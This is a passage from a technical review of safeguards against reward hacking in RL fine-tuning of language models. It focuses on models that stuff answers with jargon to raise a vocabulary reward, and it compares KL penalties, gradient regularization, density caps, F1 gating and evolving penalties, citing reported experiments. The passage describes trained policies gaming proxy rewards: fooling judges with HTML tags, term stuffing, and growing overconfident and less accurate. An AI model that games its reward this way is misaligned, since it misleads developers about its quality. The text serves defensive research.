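A KL penalty slows useful and useless drift alike. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that best balances a reward against this penalty:

new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β is the KL coefficient. With a weight of 0.2 on density, the stuffed answer's reward is 0.05 higher than the professional one's. At ExpressMind's coefficient of 0.04, the odds of stuffed over professional wording rise by a factor of e^1.25, or about 3.5. At the 0.001 used in *DeepSeek-R1*, the factor is e^50, so in practice the KL penalty doesn't limit stuffing. GRPO also scales small reward differences, which can shift the odds further.

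The penalty can still help by limiting how far the policy moves from the reference model. In *Better Call Reward*, true quality first rose as the policy moved away, then fell while the proxy kept improving. A penalty of the right strength would keep the policy near the peak, but to find the peak, the developer needs a measure of quality other than the proxy.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest steering the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward instead of holding it near its starting point. A policy is on a sharp peak if small changes to its parameters, the numbers inside the model, would greatly reduce its reward.

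The argument is that two nearly identical answers should have nearly the same true quality. If their rewards differ greatly, at least one reward is probably wrong, and sharp peaks are where such differences are common. The gradient describes how the expected reward responds to small parameter changes, and penalizing its size favors flat regions:

objective = expected reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

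The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again. In one setup, the extra steps lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Either a program or a weak judge model checked the answers during training. The table gives the share of test problems solved:

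| Training reward and model size | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a safeguard, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. The runs scored by a program are closer to vocabulary training because they combined a reward for correctness with an easier one for format. Unregularized training focused too much on format, while training with gradient regularization produced a slightly lower format score and higher accuracy.

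The method also did well with a learned reward model on general instructions. With it, a three-billion-parameter model's answers beat the reference answers in 59.2 percent of comparisons, compared with 52.8 percent when a KL penalty was used instead and 44.2 percent with neither. Periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model, as the *DeepSeek-R1* developers did, also seems to lead to flatter regions. In a summarization test, resets raised one small model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent but barely changed another's.

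Ackermann and colleagues' method probably wouldn't stop term stuffing. Replacing an ordinary word with a listed term raises a 40-word answer's density by 0.025, whether the answer already has two terms or twenty. A stuffed style may therefore be a flat maximum rather than a sharp peak, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor flat maxima that are wrong. They also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so their results don't show whether the method can offset the way this division amplifies small rewards.

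### Caps on density

A cap stops the reward from rising once term density passes a chosen level. With a cap of 0.20, the professional answer, the stuffed answer and the bare list all get the same reward, so each has an advantage of 0.58, while the plain answer has −1.73. If a perplexity limit also cuts the list's reward to 0, the list's advantage falls to −1.26, the plain answer's rises to −0.70, and the professional and stuffed answers each get 0.98. Stuffing no longer gets a higher reward than professional wording, but training still reinforces both equally.

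Withholding the extra reward may not be enough to remove a habit. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used a stronger check to audit some of the answers that had passed a weak one. When the audit only corrected the rewards of the hacks it caught, 46.4 percent of answers late in training were still hacks. Adding a penalty while auditing the same number of groups reduced this to 0.04 percent. Without the penalty, even auditing every group left 21.1, 1.4 and 8.4 percent in three runs. But in one test of a much heavier penalty, hacking fell to 2.0 percent and then climbed back to 10.2 percent, so the size of the penalty needs testing.

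A developer can add a penalty to the cap by making the credit fall above 0.20 at the same rate as it rose. The stuffed answer then earns 0.40 − 0.45, or −0.05. In a group with two plain answers, one professional answer and one stuffed answer, the advantages are −0.14, −0.14, 1.54 and −1.26, so training reinforces only the professional answer. However, a good plan for an accident with fire, chemicals and several vehicles may need enough technical terms to exceed 0.20, and this reward would penalize it for using them.

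Smooth caps are riskier than hard caps under GRPO. *OPERA* (2026), which rewards a model for reflecting before it answers, uses the tanh function so that reflection beyond a certain point earns almost nothing more. Applied to density divided by 0.1, tanh gives the professional answer 0.964 and the stuffed one 0.9998. If three professional answers and one stuffed answer tie on everything else, GRPO turns that small difference into an advantage of 1.73 for the stuffed one. A hard cap would give all four the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

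### Repetition, length, correctness and surplus terms

Counting each term once removes the reward for repetition, but it doesn't help if the stuffed answer's 18 terms are all different. A length penalty discourages long padding, as it did for the emotion words in *AffectGPT-RL*, but it can't separate the stuffed answer from the professional one because both have 40 words. The earlier results for format and brevity suggest that a gate on correctness stops the list, but the stuffed answer is correct, so it passes.

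A penalty for surplus terms is more promising. Suppose the developer knows that the task calls for the eight terms in the professional answer. That answer then has the highest F1 score, 1.00, but the list comes second with 0.80, because it has all eight terms and only four others. The stuffed answer has all eight plus ten others and scores 0.62, while the plain answer has only two of the eight and scores 0.40.

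Combining F1 with a correctness gate fixes this by reducing the list's reward to 0. The advantages become −0.29 for the plain answer, 1.37 for the professional one, 0.31 for the stuffed one and −1.39 for the list. The stuffed answer's advantage is positive only because the list lowers the group's average. Once the policy stops writing lists, stuffing has little or no advantage. However, someone has to specify the expected terms for every prompt, as with the concept F1 and decoy glossary entries described earlier.

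### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Correcting a bias in a reward model can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on math questions. Each question had a correct answer averaging 171 words, a wrong answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. An older reward model favored wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, penalized wordiness so much that they sometimes preferred the short wrong answer to the long correct one.

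Lamparth and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call reward bias substitution. A reward often favors several superficial features at once, such as length and a confident tone. If a developer penalizes one of them, the policy can still raise its reward through the others. They demonstrated this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracting a length penalty from a reward model's score. They compared no penalty with two strengths of penalty, using four runs each:

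| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened answers, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less factually accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. It is less clear whether the added confidence caused the drop in accuracy. Penalizing length discourages caveats, which would explain the more confident tone, but shorter answers may also leave the model less room to recall a fact.

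They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reliably detect this problem, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. Their proof uses a reward that adds up three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and true quality. The developer removes length from the reward. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set, so the results are the same whichever model the developer later trains.

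The effect of training depends on how the features are related in the model's own answers. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, the policy that best balances the new reward against the KL penalty is worse than before by 0.5/β, while a correlation of −0.5 makes it better by the same amount. A correlation between length and confidence shifts confidence in the same way. To know which case applies, the developer has to measure the trained policy's answers. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed included all the necessary measurements.

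The proof covers rewards of any kind, but unlike a learned bias, a term list is written by the developer, who can delete it. If the developer keeps the list and only caps term density, the policy may learn to raise its reward in other ways, such as citing more regulations or sounding more confident, if a reward model or judge also favors those features. No experiment has tested this with a vocabulary reward, but it would be unwise to assume that a policy with normal term density isn't gaming the reward in other ways.

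### Writing penalties as exploits appear

If fixing one exploit leads to another, a developer can keep looking for new ones during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate this with a method called Dynalize:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, two from each of 16 groups, along with their rewards.
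2. It looks for bad habits in the answers that scored above their group's average and describes each habit as a possible penalty. It has to find evidence in at least two groups.
3. A second pass discards any proposal that an existing penalty already covers. At most one new penalty takes effect each time.
4. A smaller judge model checks every new answer against all the active penalties, and the program deducts 0.5 points for each one that applies.
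5. The program retires a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

The proposing model works in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it. Baldo and colleagues tested the method on a counseling model, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and on a model that writes short stories. They then scored both on separate benchmarks. MindEval rates counseling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100:

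| Task and training | Best score during training | Score near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counseling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", and about 60 percent of counseling replies began with "Okay". Adding penalties raised the final counseling score by 0.45 points. The same language model proposed the penalties and judged the benchmark, which could have biased the result, but the gains were 0.46 and 0.64 with two other judges.

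The method found 20 bad habits in counseling, some of them similar to term stuffing. At step 25 it added a penalty for explaining the science behind a simple exercise when nobody had asked. At step 117 it added one for restating a person's message in "denser, more clinical language" without adding anything. The developers had not used a term list, so a policy can drift toward needlessly clinical wording even when the reward comes only from experts' preferences.

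Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred answer contained none of the known exploits and the other contained at least one, then trained a new policy. As before, the reward kept rising while quality fell, but most of the exploits were new. This result fits Lamparth and colleagues' argument and is probably the best practical reason not to rely on a single correction.

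A penalty for terms that add nothing would directly counter the incentive to stuff answers that a vocabulary reward creates. If that reward has a weight of 0.2, raising term density from 0.20 to 0.45 adds 0.05 points, while a single penalty of 0.5 subtracts ten times as much. Stuffing then lowers the expected reward if the judge applying the penalty flags stuffed answers more than 10 percentage points more often than professional ones. A judge that flags both equally often would not reduce the incentive.

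The method can penalize a habit only after it appears in the sampled answers, and the penalty for clinical paraphrase was introduced more than halfway through the 200 training steps. The most common habits became rarer but never disappeared. Having the judge read every answer also removes much of the cost advantage of matching words.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Exploit it stops | Exploit it leaves | Evidence |
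|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | A bare list | Repeated text, fluent stuffing | Wang and colleagues used one but did not test it separately |
| Repetition penalty | Copies of the same phrases | Stuffing with different terms | The formula; no test on term lists |
| KL penalty | Rapid drift | Gradual stuffing | Less hacking of a judge in math, but sometimes lower accuracy |
| Gradient regularization | Hacks on sharp peaks | Hacks on flat maxima | Better than a KL penalty in math and general instructions |
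| Cap on density | Extra reward above the cap | Stuffing that ties with good wording | *Audit Where Hacks Pay* suggests that withholding reward is often not enough |
| Counting each term once | Repeated terms | Many different terms | The formula; no separate test |
| Length penalty | Long padding | Dense stuffing, overconfidence | Mixed: better search queries for Wen and colleagues, lower factual accuracy for Lamparth and colleagues |
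| Gate on correctness | Terms in wrong answers | Stuffing in correct answers | Good results for format and brevity |
| F1 against expected terms | Irrelevant terms | Surplus synonyms, wrong relations between terms | A small, uncertain gain when combined with a judge |
| Evolving penalties | Habits a language model can recognize | New habits until it notices them | Better results in counseling and stories |

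F1 with a gate is the best choice when the developer can list the expected terms for each prompt. Without such a list, the next best option is probably a hard cap with a gate and a judge that penalizes useless terms. Adding a perplexity limit to either option involves little overhead, but it should not be the main defense.

### Checks before and during training

A developer can find many of these problems before training starts. The simplest test is to take a few dozen good expert answers and make two altered copies of each. One copy replaces ordinary words with listed terms that add nothing, and the other puts the original words in random order. The total reward should fall for both. Shuffling doesn't change the count, density or coverage of single-word terms, so it shows whether any other part of the reward penalizes nonsense.

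Fein and colleagues apply the same principle by comparing answers that differ in only one feature. The copy stuffed with expert terms should therefore keep the original answer's length and meaning. Under GRPO, even a slightly higher reward for that copy is a warning sign.

The next test uses the model's own answers but still needs no training. The developer samples, say, 16 answers to each prompt and reads the one with the highest reward. If these top answers contain more useless terms than the others, training will probably push the policy to use more of them. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing corrections to a reward with this kind of selection or a short training run. They also advise repeating the test with at least two models from different families, because the same reward can affect each differently.

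Two comparison runs are worth adding during training, one without the vocabulary reward and one with shuffled term scores. Gwak and Ritter suggest the second.

The developer should also plot term density against correctness during training. Rising density is harmless if correctness rises too and density stays within the range of comparable expert documents. If density keeps rising after correctness levels off, the policy is probably learning to stuff. The same plot should include length, stated confidence and the share of technical words that are not on the list, since the policy may learn to exploit any of them. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient grew larger when the policy began hacking their judge, so gradient size could be another warning sign, although it might not rise if the stuffing occurs at a flat maximum of the reward.

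Finally, experts should grade answers from the trained policy on criteria that the reward did not use, without knowing which run produced them. Developers can't use the reward to choose between runs, because a worse model can score higher. In the counseling experiment, the worse model had an average reward model score of 1.00, compared with 0.92 for the better one. To check for term stuffing, the experts can cross out every technical term that an answer could lose without becoming less accurate, less precise or harder to act on. If they cross out more terms in the run with the vocabulary reward than in the run without it, the reward has taught the policy to stuff terms.
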